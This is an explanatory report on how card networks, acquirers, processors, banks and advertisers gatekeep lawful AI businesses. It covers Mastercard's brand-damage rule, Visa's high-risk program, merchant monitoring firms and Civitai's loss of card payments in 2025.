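# How payment companies, banks and advertising networks restrict lawful AI businesses

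## Who stands between an AI business and its customers

Companies that sell AI services online rely on other private companies to collect customers' payments, hold their money and advertise their services. A card company, bank or advertising network in one of these roles is an intermediary. The AI business needs it to sell or be found, but it is neither the business's customer nor its regulator. Intermediaries have wide freedom to choose whom they serve, so a lawful service can end up with no way to collect payment. Legal gambling, cannabis and pornography businesses had this problem before AI companies did.

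Cards matter most because customers use them for so much of their retail spending. In the United Kingdom they made up 61 percent of all payments in 2023 and almost 86 percent of the value of retail transactions, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2025). A business that sells monthly subscriptions across borders has few easy substitutes for cards.

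### One 20-dollar subscription

Suppose a customer pays $20 a month by card for an AI image service. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, sets the rules for card payments and routes them between banks. Her card comes from an issuer, which the Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review into the supply of card-acquiring services* (2021) defines as a bank or other organisation that the network licenses to provide cards. The seller's acquirer is the bank or licensed firm that brings the seller into the network and is responsible to the network for the seller's conduct. Rather than going to an acquirer, many small sellers open an account with a payment processor such as Stripe or PayPal, which works under an acquirer or acts as one.

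Visa (2025) describes the steps of a card payment in its annual report. When the customer subscribes, the merchant sends the details of the sale to the acquirer, through its processor if it has one. The acquirer sends them to Visa, and Visa sends them to the issuer, which checks the customer's balance or credit line. Once the payment is approved, the issuer charges the customer's account and pays the acquirer the price less an interchange fee. The acquirer then pays the merchant the price less its own fee, the merchant discount.

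Round numbers show how thin the acquirer's slice is. If interchange came to 40 cents and the merchant discount to 70, the issuer would pass on $19.60 and the merchant would receive $19.30. The acquirer would have 30 cents left, out of which it must pay the network's charges and its own costs. (Real rates vary by card, country and type of merchant.)

SCL's *How Card-based Merchant Acquiring Really Works* stresses that each of these parties has its own contracts. The customer has an agreement with her issuer, and the issuer and the acquirer each have one with the network. Mastercard (2025) requires the acquirer to sign a written agreement directly with every seller, with a large exception for sellers brought in by a registered payment facilitator, a type of processor that signs with them instead. A small AI company may therefore have a contract only with its processor, and it normally has none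 with Visa or Mastercard.

The network controls the merchant through the acquirer. Under Mastercard's rules, the acquirer is responsible for any merchant's failure to comply, including merchants that a facilitator signed up. An acquirer that submits sales for a seller without a valid agreement can be charged up to $2,500 a day for that seller. At 30 cents a sale, that equals the acquirer's income from more than 8,000 subscriptions. This penalty is for missing paperwork, and the comparison is crude, but it suggests why an acquirer has little reason to defend a small customer whose product worries the network.

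### Where the chain can break

The issuer can decline a single payment. It can also decline payments by category, because the message it receives includes a merchant category code, a four-digit number that identifies the type of business. Either way, the merchant loses some sales but keeps its account.

A refusal by the processor does more damage. In the FAQ for its *Prohibited and Restricted Businesses List*, Stripe tells owners that their business "might be legal" but that Stripe still cannot take it. It cites rules that apply to Stripe, requirements from its financial partners, and its own exposure to risk. The acquirer behind the processor may also decline the merchant or tell the processor to drop it. The network can in turn act on the acquirer. When Mastercard learns that a merchant is breaking a rule, it may notify and penalise the acquirer, which must promptly make the merchant stop.

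Each company in the chain of contracts passes instructions down to the next, but the explanation often doesn't reach the merchant. One of PayPal's stock notices for limited accounts cites local laws, PayPal's policies or those of its partner banks and card networks, without specifying which. Stripe warns that it sometimes may not be allowed to share full details. Merchants also learn about card fees second-hand, from acquirers, and the Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2026) concluded that Visa and Mastercard do not explain their fees clearly enough to acquirers. The regulator has ordered both networks to explain them better by July 2027, but the order covers only fees and does not entitle merchants to learn who decided to drop them as customers.

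An AI company that blames Visa or Mastercard for losing its account may only be repeating what its processor told it. A card network that denies involvement may be telling the truth about that decision, even if an acquirer acted out of fear of the network's rules.

### The lists of terminated merchants

A merchant that loses one processor can apply to another, but most processors automatically reject applicants listed in Mastercard's MATCH database or Visa's VMSS. According to Stripe's customer guide *Terminated merchant files*, acquirers must check every applicant against both databases and report merchants they terminate for reasons the networks specify. Mastercard gives them one business day to report. An entry lasts five years and names the principal owners as well as the company, so it can make it harder for a founder's next company to get a processor.

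Some of the reasons are numerical thresholds. A chargeback is a payment that the customer disputes and the bank takes back. A merchant qualifies for MATCH when, in one month, its Mastercard chargebacks exceed 1 percent of its Mastercard sales and total at least $5,000. For the $20 image service, that means 250 chargebacks in a month with fewer than 25,000 sales. In Stripe's example, a business with 125 sales has six chargebacks worth $6,250, a ratio of 4.8 percent. It qualifies when its account is terminated, even if it later wins all six disputes. Visa's threshold is 1,000 disputes and a ratio of 1.8 percent in a month, and Visa lists the merchant only if the merchant then fails to fix the problem.

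Other reasons for listing leave more to judgment. MATCH code 10 covers violations of Mastercard's standards, including the prohibited transactions in chapter 5 of its rules. That chapter also contains the brand-damage rule, which lets Mastercard bar a legal sale that could harm its reputation. As the code is written, a merchant that made such a sale can be listed in the same database as a convicted fraudster. Outsiders cannot easily establish how often acquirers use the code this way, because the lists are closed and Stripe does not disclose MATCH information even to the users concerned.

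Only the acquirer that added a merchant to the MATCH list can remove that merchant. It can do so only if the listing was an error, or if the listing was for poor data security and the merchant has since complied. Visa does not accept appeals directly from merchants.

### Resellers, bank accounts and advertising

Some AI developers sell through a reseller, called a merchant of record, instead of taking card payments themselves. The reseller sells the subscription in its own name, handles refunds and sales tax, and pays the developer what remains. Online marketplaces do something similar for many small sellers at once. This makes it easier for a developer to start selling, but it adds another company that can drop the developer. Mastercard requires marketplaces to verify who their sellers are, sign a contract with each, and keep checking that sales are legal and take place "in an ethical manner".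 The arrangement also has to be open, because Visa treats a merchant as a launderer if it passes off another's sales as its own, and acquirers list it as one.

Each of these routes ends in an ordinary bank account. The acquirer or reseller pays the money into it, and the business pays wages and computing bills from it. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of scheme and processing fees* (2024) defines account-to-account payments as those that move money straight from the payer's bank account to the payee's. These payments avoid the card networks, but a company without a bank account can't receive them. Banks can turn a business away because it might cost them money or because of reputation risk, the risk that serving it will worsen the public's view of the bank.

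Advertising networks, such as those of Google and Meta, sell space on websites and in apps and decide which advertisers may buy it. A business they refuse can still charge its customers, but it attracts fewer of them.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on more than a hundred sources and maps 11 kinds of technology behind AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of real people who did not agree to them). The map includes payment processors, advertising platforms, search engines, app stores, and cloud and sign-in providers. The researchers were looking for places to stop abuse, but lawful AI businesses depend on many of the same companies, so the map is also a fair guide to who might refuse to serve them.

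### How concentrated the chain is

Card networks are the part of the payment chain with the fewest companies. The shares below are calculated from Visa's comparison of its 2024 payments volume with that of four rivals.

| Card network | Payments volume, 2024 | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | $13,433 billion | 56.5% |
| Mastercard | $8,014 billion | 33.7% |
| American Express | $1,750 billion | 7.4% |
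| JCB | $319 billion | 1.3% |
| Diners Club / Discover | $253 billion | 1.1% |

The comparison leaves out UnionPay, the dominant network in China. Nilson Report's *Global Network Card Results Worldwide* (2026) includes it and counts 828 billion purchases across six networks in 2025, about 41 percent of them on Visa. The figures without UnionPay are more relevant to a Western AI company. In the United States, Nilson Report's *Mastercard and Visa Cards in the US* (2026) recorded purchases of $7.03 trillion on Visa cards and $2.96 trillion on Mastercard cards in 2025. Visa is still growing. Its quarterly payments volume passed $4 trillion for the first time in 2026, its chief executive said on the *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

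Acquiring and processing are less concentrated. Digital Transactions' *How Top U.S. Acquirers Ranking Changed Following Acquisitions* (2026) gives estimated US volumes for 2025 of $2.8 trillion for Global Payments, $2.5 trillion for JPMorgan Chase and $2.2 trillion for Fiserv. Stripe follows with $902.5 billion. PayPal has $585 billion and the Dutch firm Adyen has $316 billion. TSG (2026), the consultancy that produced the ranking, says the top five handle about two-thirds of the volume it tracks, which would give Global Payments roughly a fifth and Stripe around 7 percent.

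That 7 percent understates Stripe's place in the AI industry. Stripe (2026) counts "all of the top AI companies" among its more than 5 million business users, though this is its own promotional claim and does not mean that those firms use only Stripe. Stripe is also moving into the supply of AI. In August 2026 it confirmed that it was buying OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put the price at more than $8 billion.

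These shares determine how much a refusal matters. A merchant that breaks one processor's own policy can try another processor, but a Visa or Mastercard rule applies at every acquirer in that network, and few online sellers could survive on customers who carry neither card. Competition offers limited relief from network rules. The Payment Systems Regulator found that both networks face ineffective competitive constraints on the acquiring side of the UK market. Its concern was fees, but merchants that must accept a network's fees for lack of an alternative will also find its content rules hard to avoid.

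### What counts as gatekeeping

Gatekeeping means that an intermediary refuses to serve a business, or serves it only on conditions, and so decides what the business can sell or whether buyers can find it.

Outright refusal is the plainest form. Stripe will not serve sellers of sexually explicit material, text included, even where the material is legal. Refusal can reach suppliers too. A software firm that aims more than a quarter of its services at marijuana sellers may use Stripe for that work in Australia, Canada, the European Union, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and nowhere else. An AI company that forecasts stock for licensed dispensaries in Colorado would be out, though it never touches the drug. (US federal law still prohibits marijuana, so "legal" here means legal in the state.)

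An intermediary may instead let a seller keep its account if the seller changes what it offers or how it polices its users. Stripe approves platforms that host other people's content only if they have controls to detect and remove illegal material, and it will reconsider a rejected business that has removed the forbidden items.

The remaining form of gatekeeping is a higher price. Network rules class some trades as high-risk, which brings registration, extra checks and higher fees. A higher fee is gatekeeping when an acquirer charges it because of the merchant's trade, but not when the acquirer charges it because that merchant's customers keep demanding their money back.

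The definition excludes three kinds of lost service. A bank that freezes an account under a court order is carrying out a judge's decision. Similarly, when Mastercard bars acquirers from serving merchants controlled by a government under US sanctions, it is following US government policy. A processor that drops a merchant for fraud or unpaid refunds makes its own decision, but it bases that decision on how the merchant treated its buyers and would do the same whatever the merchant sold.

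These categories overlap in practice. Officials sometimes request restrictions that they have no power to order. An acquirer that dislikes a product can cite its chargebacks as the reason for refusing it. Some lawful trades do produce more chargebacks than others, so a neutral threshold may affect an unpopular sector most even if nobody intended that.

### Four kinds of seller

Arguments about payment refusals often go wrong because the two sides have different sellers in mind. Four kinds are worth keeping apart.

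| Seller | AI example | What the intermediary has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal product | An app that digitally undresses people in photographs, on offer in Minnesota | Whether the law of the place bans it |
| Legal product with illegal uses | Civitai, a model-hosting site where users share AI models and generate images | How much control over users is enough |
| Legal but unpopular product | A chatbot that writes sexually explicit fiction for adults | Whether to serve a lawful trade that many people dislike |
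| Ordinary business misclassified | A tool that draws anatomy for medical students, which an automated check takes for pornography | Whether it has the facts right |

The first row varies by jurisdiction. In May 2026 Minnesota passed a law that forbids anyone who controls a website or app from letting users "nudify" an image. Ding and colleagues read 63 earlier state laws on AI-made intimate imagery and found that only five explicitly addressed technology companies. The great majority targeted the individuals who make, solicit or share the pictures. In states that target only individuals, the same app may count as a legal product with illegal uses, even though it is hard to think of a harmless use for it. Card rules tend to apply the law of the stricter place. Mastercard, for example, requires marketplaces to confirm that each sale is legal where the marketplace, the cardholder and the outside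 seller are.

Misclassification is probably the hardest of the four to see from outside, because a business that quietly recovers its account leaves no public trace. The anatomy tool is an invented example, but real complaints of this type are common enough that Stripe has published an answer to owners who lost their accounts for gambling and insist that they offer none. Stripe explains that its gambling category also includes games of skill with cash prizes, sweepstakes and charity raffles. Some of those owners therefore read the category more narrowly than Stripe does, and an AI image service that pays $500 for the best picture of the month could make the same mistake. Others may be right about their own business. They can write to the processor, but if the dispute is over the merchant category code, Mastercard makes the final decision, and they have no contract with Mastercard.

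## Card network rules on illegal, brand-damaging and high-risk sales

Visa and Mastercard restrict sales that are illegal, sales that are legal but, in the network's opinion, damaging to its brand, and sales from high-risk trades, which the network allows but considers prone to lawbreaking. These three grounds are often confused in disputes over AI services, although different people decide each one and the consequences for the merchant differ.

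| Ground | Who decides | What happens to the merchant | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegality | Lawmakers and courts, though the network may act before a court does | It must stop the sale | An app that undresses people in photographs, sold in Minnesota |
| Brand damage | The network | It must stop the sale, even if the sale is legal | An AI-drawn comic about incest between adults, sold where such fiction is legal |
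| High risk | The network, by type of business | It may sell, under supervision and at a higher price | A site selling AI-generated pornography of invented adults |

### Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7

A single rule in Mastercard's June 2026 rulebook forbids merchants and acquirers from submitting any transaction that is illegal or that, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation", may damage Mastercard's goodwill or reflect badly on its trademarks. Mastercard enforces both prohibitions through a programme called BRAM, which also appears in its *Anti-Piracy Policy*.

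Mastercard's rule requires a sale to comply with any law that applies to the acquirer, the issuer, the merchant, the cardholder, the card or Mastercard itself. An AI companion service in Berlin could therefore obey German law and still breach the rule by selling explicit chat to a cardholder in a country that bans pornography. The rule does not require Mastercard to wait for a court or regulator to find that anyone broke the law.

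Mastercard's rule on brand damage prohibits the sale of products, including images, that are "patently offensive" and lack "serious artistic value", such as images of non-consensual sex, the sexual exploitation of a minor, mutilation or bestiality. Many countries already outlaw much of this material. The clause also covers any other material that Mastercard "deems unacceptable to sell in connection with a Mark", and it sets no legal test for that decision.

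Mastercard's wording about offensiveness and artistic value resembles the obscenity test that the US Supreme Court set in *Miller v. California* (1973). Under that test, a work is also not obscene if it has serious literary, political or scientific value, and a jury judges its offensiveness by community standards. Mastercard's rule mentions only artistic value, and the company makes the judgment itself.

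In the June 2025 edition, Mastercard's rule referred only to "an image". A year later, Mastercard specified that the image may be captured from life, digitally altered or generated by AI, and added the unauthorised synthetic depiction of a real person's likeness to its examples. The first change probably alters little, since "an image" already covered AI images. The example about likeness matters more because it does not mention sex, although it follows a list of sexual and violent images and sexual deepfakes are surely its main target. A service that makes mocking videos of politicians could argue that satire is not patently offensive, but it would have to do so through its acquirer, and Mastercard would decide.

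The new wording appeared within a year of letters from 47 attorneys general. The letters, described in NAAG's *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025), urged Visa, Mastercard and others to act against AI-made intimate imagery. The timing alone does not show that they caused the change. The networks also face legal risk. In July 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Visa must still face allegations that it knew about and profited from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub, according to Law360's *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn*. The allegations remain unproven, but facing them gives a network a motive to write broad rules.

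### How the rule reaches a merchant

Most AI companies have no contract with Mastercard, so Mastercard applies its rules to them through their contracts with acquirers. Mastercard requires every agreement between an acquirer and a merchant to contain the substance of Rules 5.5 to 5.15, which include the brand-damage rule. A merchant may therefore have agreed to that rule without reading Mastercard's rulebook.

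Mastercard's Rule 5.2 makes the acquirer responsible for its merchants, both to Mastercard and to the other banks in the network. The acquirer must monitor its merchants continuously, and it is also responsible for outside firms that a merchant uses in connection with its card business. Under Rule 5.2.1, a notice about one of a merchant's locations requires the acquirer to bring all of them into compliance. An acquirer that thinks a penalty is wrong may ask Mastercard's chief franchise officer to review it, but the rule doesn't give the merchant that right.

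The penalties for illegal or brand-damaging sales are much larger than the $2,500 a day for a missing contract. Mastercard may charge the acquirer $200,000 for each merchant involved. It may instead charge $2,500 a day, backdated to the start of the breach, but only if the acquirer has "clear and convincing evidence" that the breach began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice. Eighty days at $2,500 comes to $200,000, so the daily rate reduces the penalty for an acquirer that can prove the breach was recent. An acquirer that ignores a notice, or receives several, may also have to pay for an audit of its whole acquiring business.

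Visa's rulebook (Visa, 2024) similarly lets it permanently ban a merchant, or the people who run it, "for any reasons it deems appropriate", and lists brand-damaging transactions as one such reason. An acquirer that fails to terminate a merchant must cover all of Visa's resulting costs, including lawyers' fees. In Europe, the acquirer may appeal with proof that a ban is impractical or unwarranted. Visa (2023) also reminds acquirers, in a guide to its high-risk programme, that their contracts with merchants must give Visa the right to limit or end those contracts.

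### Mastercard's 2021 standards for adult content

Pornography is the clearest case of a trade that the networks permit under supervision. Mastercard tightened its conditions in April 2021. Verdeschi (2021), writing for the company in *Protecting our network, protecting you*, explained that smartphones had made it easy for anyone to upload video, and that sites could no longer be sure who was in it or whether they had agreed. Mastercard already required acquirers to register adult merchants, and acquirers would now also have to certify that each merchant could monitor, block and remove illegal content.

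The merchant must check the age and identity of everyone depicted and everyone who uploads, and keep documented proof of consent. It must review content before publication and resolve complaints about illegal or non-consensual material within seven working days. Anyone depicted can appeal to have the content removed. CommerceGate, a payment processor, told its merchants they had until 15 October 2021 to comply, after which Mastercard or the acquirers could start imposing fines. It added that Mastercard had not yet published the full text of the rules.

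Mastercard's rules cover how a site presents its content as well as the content itself. Segpay, another processor, quotes a provision that forbids merchants from marketing their sites, or allowing search terms, in a way that would "give the impression" that the site contains child exploitation or non-consensual acts. A site can break this rule by putting a misleading label on a lawful video of consenting actors.

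These standards fit AI services badly. An image of an invented person has no performer whose passport the site could copy. A generator also makes pictures on demand, so reviewing content "before publication" would mean checking each one before the customer sees it. Automated filters can do some of this checking, but they cannot reliably detect whether a face belongs to a real private individual who never agreed to appear. The standards work well where users upload a photograph of someone for the AI to alter, because that person is real and it makes sense to require their consent.

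### Visa's Integrity Risk Program

Visa replaced its Global Brand Protection Program with the Integrity Risk Program in May 2023. The new program covers types of business that Visa describes as legal but more likely, without proper controls, to process payments for things that may be illegal. Visa sorts them into tiers according to the harm it fears. The AI examples below are inferences from Visa's categories.

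| Tier | Harm that concerns Visa | Trades covered | AI business that might qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm to health, safety or wellbeing | Adult content, dating and escorts, gambling, pharmacies | A site selling AI-generated pornography |
| 2 | Financial loss | Cryptocurrency, file-sharing services, games of skill | An AI art contest with an entry fee and cash prizes |
| 3 | Deceptive marketing or breaches of regulation | Some trading platforms, telemarketing, "negative option" subscriptions, cross-border tobacco | An app whose free trial becomes a paid subscription unless the user cancels |

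Almost all of these categories apply only to sales made without the card present, which is how AI companies sell. Tier 3 could apply to developers whose products don't involve sex or gambling, because so many apps use free trials.

An acquirer must register with Visa before it signs any merchant in these trades. To register, it must apply, pay a one-time fee and pass a financial review. It needs separate approval for each tier 1 category, so an acquirer cleared for dating sites must apply again before it can take adult content merchants. Visa examines the acquirer's controls at the start, and the acquirer then assesses itself every year. For each tier 1 merchant, the acquirer must investigate the merchant's controls, attest that they are satisfactory and register the merchant with Visa. Under the 2023 guide, the acquirer had to make a new attestation every year. In a later statement, Visa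 requires acquirers to certify compliance every quarter. An acquirer with no other adult content merchants would have to do all this for one small AI company, so many would probably decline without looking at the product.

Visa's conditions for adult merchants resemble Mastercard's. According to Visa's *Combatting illegal activity*, a merchant must keep records sufficient to verify that every person depicted is an adult and agreed to take part. It must resolve complaints within five business days, remove illegal content immediately, and obey the law in both the buyer's and the seller's locations. If a merchant cannot or will not comply, the acquirer must tell Visa and stop serving the merchant.

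Visa also applies its content rules to synthetic material, and did so earlier and more explicitly than Mastercard. Its 2024 rulebook bars the use of its network to buy "computer-generated images, cartoons, simulation, or any other media" that involve child sexual abuse, incest, bestiality, rape or other non-consensual sex, or non-consensual mutilation. Because the ban covers cartoons, it applies even if no one was harmed in making the picture. Some of this material, notably sexual images of children, is illegal in many countries even when computer-generated, but much of the rest is lawful fiction in many places. As written, the ban would extend to a chatbot's role-play about incest between two fictional adults.

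Adult merchants take payments under merchant category code 5967, officially titled "Direct Marketing – Inbound Teleservices Merchant". *What You Need to Know about VIRP Updates* (Feebeck, 2026) reports that Visa began enforcing updated standards in late 2025 and now requires this code for AI-generated adult content. A merchant that uses a different code may face enforcement for miscoding, even if everything it sells is legal.

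A general image service that permits some nudity therefore risks being reported for miscoding if it uses an ordinary software code, but if it uses code 5967, it pays more and loses every processor that refuses adult merchants. The detailed conditions that would help it choose are in a guide written for acquirers and marked "Visa Confidential".

#### What the surcharge costs

Visa adds a surcharge to payments under certain codes, including 5967. In 2024, the US rate was 10 cents a payment plus 10 basis points (0.10 percent) of the value. For example, a $20 payment to an adult AI service would incur a surcharge of 12 cents, or $600 a month for 5,000 such payments. The 12 cents is 40 percent of the 30 cents that the acquirer kept in the earlier example, so the acquirer will presumably pass the surcharge on.

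G2 Risk Solutions' *Visa Integrity Risk Program* (2025) lists a lower European rate of 2 cents a payment plus 0.10 percent, in force since April 2024. At that rate, the same service would pay $200 a month. The fixed fee takes up a larger share of small purchases. At the US rate, the surcharge would be 2.1 percent on a $5 pack of image credits, compared with 0.6 percent on the $20 subscription.

Some merchants also pay to register. CommerceGate (2023) listed a $500 application fee and a $500 annual renewal fee for merchants under the newly added codes, which include the one for subscriptions. The renewal fee would be about 4 percent of yearly sales for a free-trial app with 50 subscribers paying $20 a month, and about 0.04 percent for one with 5,000 subscribers at the same price.

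### The firms that monitor merchants

Acquirers have to watch thousands of websites, and an industry of monitoring firms has developed to do it for them. These firms scan merchants' sites, compare them with network rules and report problems to the acquirer or processor that hired them. The merchant being reported on has no contract with the monitoring firm.

Mastercard has increased the demand for merchant monitoring. According to CentroBill's *Mastercard MMP 2026*, since 1 January 2026 a new merchant's website must be scanned before its first payment, and monitoring must extend to members-only areas. LegitScript, a large monitoring firm, says in *Navigating Changes to Mastercard’s Merchant Monitoring Program* (2025) that its first scan takes minutes, and that its staff and software use passwords supplied by clients to see behind a login. Deadlines are also getting shorter, at least for fraud.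 Equifax's *Beyond Compliance* (2026) reports that Mastercard now gives acquirers 72 hours to investigate a suspected scam merchant.

Scanning works reasonably well for a shop or a video site, where the goods are on display. An image generator is harder to scan because most of what it might produce does not exist until a customer asks for it. A clean gallery and terms of service that ban explicit images don't prove that the generator's filters work.

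Feebeck (2025) wrote in *Deepfake; Real Risk* that LegitScript's analysts had seen card networks send notices about AI image sites that looked benign and had no apparent adult marketing. Because safeguards are often difficult to verify from outside, LegitScript proactively reports such merchants as an elevated risk. An image service can therefore be flagged before anyone has found a prohibited image on it.

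LegitScript sells monitoring, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Feebeck doesn't say how many notices there were or what the networks alleged in them. Some of the harmless-looking sites may have been producing abusive images for anyone who asked. But LegitScript's account of its own reporting practice is first-hand, and that practice alone is enough to worry an acquirer, because one that keeps a merchant after such a report will find it harder to claim it didn't know of the risk if something goes wrong.

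LegitScript reports merchants with some fictional depictions of bestiality or non-consensual sex as elevated-risk, which lets the acquirer ask them to remove the material, as Feebeck explains. If such depictions are the main thing a merchant sells, LegitScript reports it as non-compliant with Visa's programme. The acquirer then decides what to do, so LegitScript's interpretation of Visa's rule can settle the matter before Visa has looked at it.

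Visa reports a fivefold increase between 2020 and 2024 in cases where acquirers corrected or terminated non-compliant merchants. It credits its AI tools for the increase but gives no underlying numbers. The figure does not separate merchants that fixed a problem from those that lost their accounts, or illegal sales from lawful ones that broke a Visa rule.

### Why processors refuse more than the rules require

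Acquirers' real margins are private, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose an acquirer earns $6,000 a year from an AI image service, at 30 cents on each of 20,000 payments from roughly 1,700 monthly subscribers. Suppose too that a breach of Rule 5.12.7 would cost it $2,500 a day for ten days, or $25,000. The acquirer breaks even if the yearly chance of that penalty is 24 percent ($6,000 divided by $25,000). Few merchants are that risky, so on these numbers the acquirer should take the business.

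The $25,000 penalty applies only if the acquirer can prove when the breach began. Otherwise, Mastercard may charge $200,000, which would lower the break-even chance to 3 percent. If checks and monitoring used up $4,000 of the $6,000, the break-even chance would be 8 percent with the smaller penalty and 1 percent with the larger.

If 100 such services applied and five of them each caused a $200,000 penalty within the year, the acquirer would earn $600,000 from accepting them all and pay $1 million in penalties. It would serve the other 95 if it could identify those five in advance. Otherwise it would do better to refuse all 100, which would leave 95 services that broke no rule without an account. The acquirer refuses because it bears the whole penalty but keeps only a small share of each sale, not because Mastercard's rule requires it to.

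The processor could raise its price instead. To cover a 5 percent chance of a $200,000 penalty, it would need $10,000 a year from each service, which adds 20 cents to every payment. This creates a market for processors that specialize in high-risk merchants. A mass-market processor that signs up most customers quickly on standard terms has less reason to investigate a few difficult ones.

The probability of a penalty is the least certain number in this calculation. Mastercard "may" impose these charges, but outsiders do not know how often it does. If penalties for AI merchants are very rare, the expected losses justify much less caution than processors show, and processors may be refusing these merchants for other reasons, such as chargebacks or their own reputations.

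Stripe's list of prohibited businesses is consistent with this logic. Both networks allow adult content if the merchant registers and meets their conditions, and Visa has assigned it a code. Stripe refuses the entire category, and in January 2024 it added AI-generated adult content to its list. A site that sells AI pictures of invented adults can therefore comply with the law and both networks' rules and still be unable to use Stripe. The same is true of a publisher of erotic stories written with AI, even though the stories have no performers whose consent it would need.

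Stripe cites its own exposure to risk as one reason for its list, but does not attribute the list to a calculation of this kind. A blanket refusal also costs less to run than judging each merchant, and it lets Stripe avoid registering and supervising adult businesses. It mainly harms the merchants that would have passed an individual review.

### The networks' claim to allow all lawful purchases

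Mastercard and Visa both deny that they obstruct legal sales. After Steam and itch.io removed adult games from sale or from search results in 2025, Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) stated that the company had not required any restrictions on game sites and that "we allow all lawful purchases on our network." Visa has said, "If a transaction is legal, our policy is to process the transaction."

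Mastercard's statement that it allows all lawful purchases is hard to reconcile with its own rulebook. The edition in force that August barred transactions that were illegal or that, in Mastercard's sole discretion, might damage its goodwill. The second ground would be unnecessary if Mastercard allowed every lawful purchase. The 2026 edition kept that ground and lengthened the list of examples.

Visa can ban a merchant for any reason it thinks appropriate, and it forbids sales of cartoons and simulations on themes that are lawful in many countries. It also bars products whose sellers claim effects like those of prescription or recreational drugs, "irrespective of claims of legality". This rule is weaker evidence that Visa restricts lawful sales, because some of those claims of legality will be false. Although Visa writes the content standards that acquirers must make merchants follow, it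 says it does not moderate what merchants sell and cannot see the specific goods in each payment. This is true only of individual payments.

The networks might reply that they are describing how they use their powers, and that they reserve the brand-damage rule for material close to the edge of the law. Visa's published example supports them. Police in the Asia-Pacific region gave Visa intelligence about a merchant linked to non-consensual adult content, and Visa told the acquirers to make the merchant comply promptly or stop processing its payments. Few people would object to that, but the case involved suspected illegality, which Visa could have handled without any rule about its reputation.

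Acquirers, however, have to plan for the rule as written. If Mastercard charged an acquirer $200,000 over a lawful but embarrassing AI product, a press statement would be a poor defence, because the rule leaves the judgment to Mastercard and a Mastercard official would hear the request for review. Neither network's statement includes the number of lawful sales that the network has stopped to protect its brand, which is the figure that would best support the statement.

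## AI platforms that lost card payments or changed their products to keep them

Conditional access is a form of gatekeeping in which an intermediary serves a business only if the business changes what its product does. For example, a payment processor might require an image site to block pictures of celebrities. A requirement to pay fees on time doesn't count, because it leaves the product unchanged.

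Websites tighten their rules for many reasons, including bad press, new laws and their owners' scruples, and some may blame a bank for changes they made for other reasons. A new rule is therefore weak evidence of pressure from a bank or payment company unless there is also evidence of who asked for it and what the site stood to lose.

### Civitai in 2025

Many of the models that users share on Civitai are small add-on files that let a general image generator produce a particular style, object or face. Gorwa and Veale (2023) write in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that Civitai differed from other hosts because it showed large thumbnails of what each model could make, linked to an outside service that would run the model, and let users post the results and their own altered models on the site.

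By 2025 Civitai was selling image generation itself. Customers paid by card for memberships and for Buzz, the site's currency, which they spent on making images. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* notes that the outlet's reporters had repeatedly shown people using the site to make sexual content of others without their consent.

Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. It banned depictions of incest, self-harm and fetishes involving bodily excretions, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also banned pictures of guns pointed at people and of "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. Civitai still allowed likenesses of real people, but made them harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from them.

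In its post about the April rules, Civitai cited scrutiny from regulators, legislators and the public, while 404 Media reported pressure from payment processors. A month later, Civitai confirmed that processors had played a part, telling users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the changes "were required just to initiate discussions with specialist payment processors". Civitai therefore adopted the April rules at least partly so that it could apply to new processors. Conditional access has to include such cases, since a company that needs a new processor is in an even weaker position than one that wants to keep its old one.

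Civitai lost its existing account despite the new rules. On 20 May it announced that its processor would stop serving it on Friday 23 May, but the processor stopped a day early, without warning. Civitai said that some payment companies treat generative AI platforms as high-risk, especially those that allow mature content from users, "even when it's legal and moderated". It said the processors had decided that the site was still "outside their comfort zone".

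Civitai gave up part of its catalogue to keep card payments, but lost them anyway. When users asked why it did not then restore its old rules, Civitai said that doing so would end its talks with other processors.

The cut-off also affected people who had posted nothing controversial. Monthly members who did not switch to an annual plan would drop to the free tier at renewal. Civitai paid creators from a pool that depended on the previous month's revenue, so it warned them to expect smaller payments in June.

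#### The ban on real people

On 22 May, the day the processor left, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image based on a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) described this as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the company had to complete the removal that week. The ban covered content of every rating. Civitai gave the example of fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face.

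*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai and found that 33,804 of them, about 15 percent, were add-on models that reproduced the likeness of real people.

Civitai also cited two laws, the US Take It Down Act, signed that week, and the European Union's AI Act. Neither law explains a ban this broad. The Take It Down Act covers intimate images published without consent, and the AI Act at that time mainly required people to label deepfakes. A drawing of Harrison Ford wearing a hat would not violate either law, although the actor or a film studio might object on other grounds.

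Either the payment companies demanded more than the law required, or Civitai went further than they asked because a total ban is cheaper than checking consent for thousands of people. The announcement is consistent with both explanations. Civitai said it was working on standards for verifying consent, which might let some likenesses return.

#### After the cards stopped

Civitai told customers that cryptocurrency payments should be available within days. Direct bank transfers through ACH, available only to US customers, would follow a week later, and cards would be back "next month". Until cards returned, a new customer in Germany would have had to pay in cryptocurrency.

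Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, banned the use of its models for sexually explicit content from the end of July. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would remove Stability's core models from its generator on 30 July. Because this restriction came from a model supplier, Civitai could not have avoided it by changing card processors.

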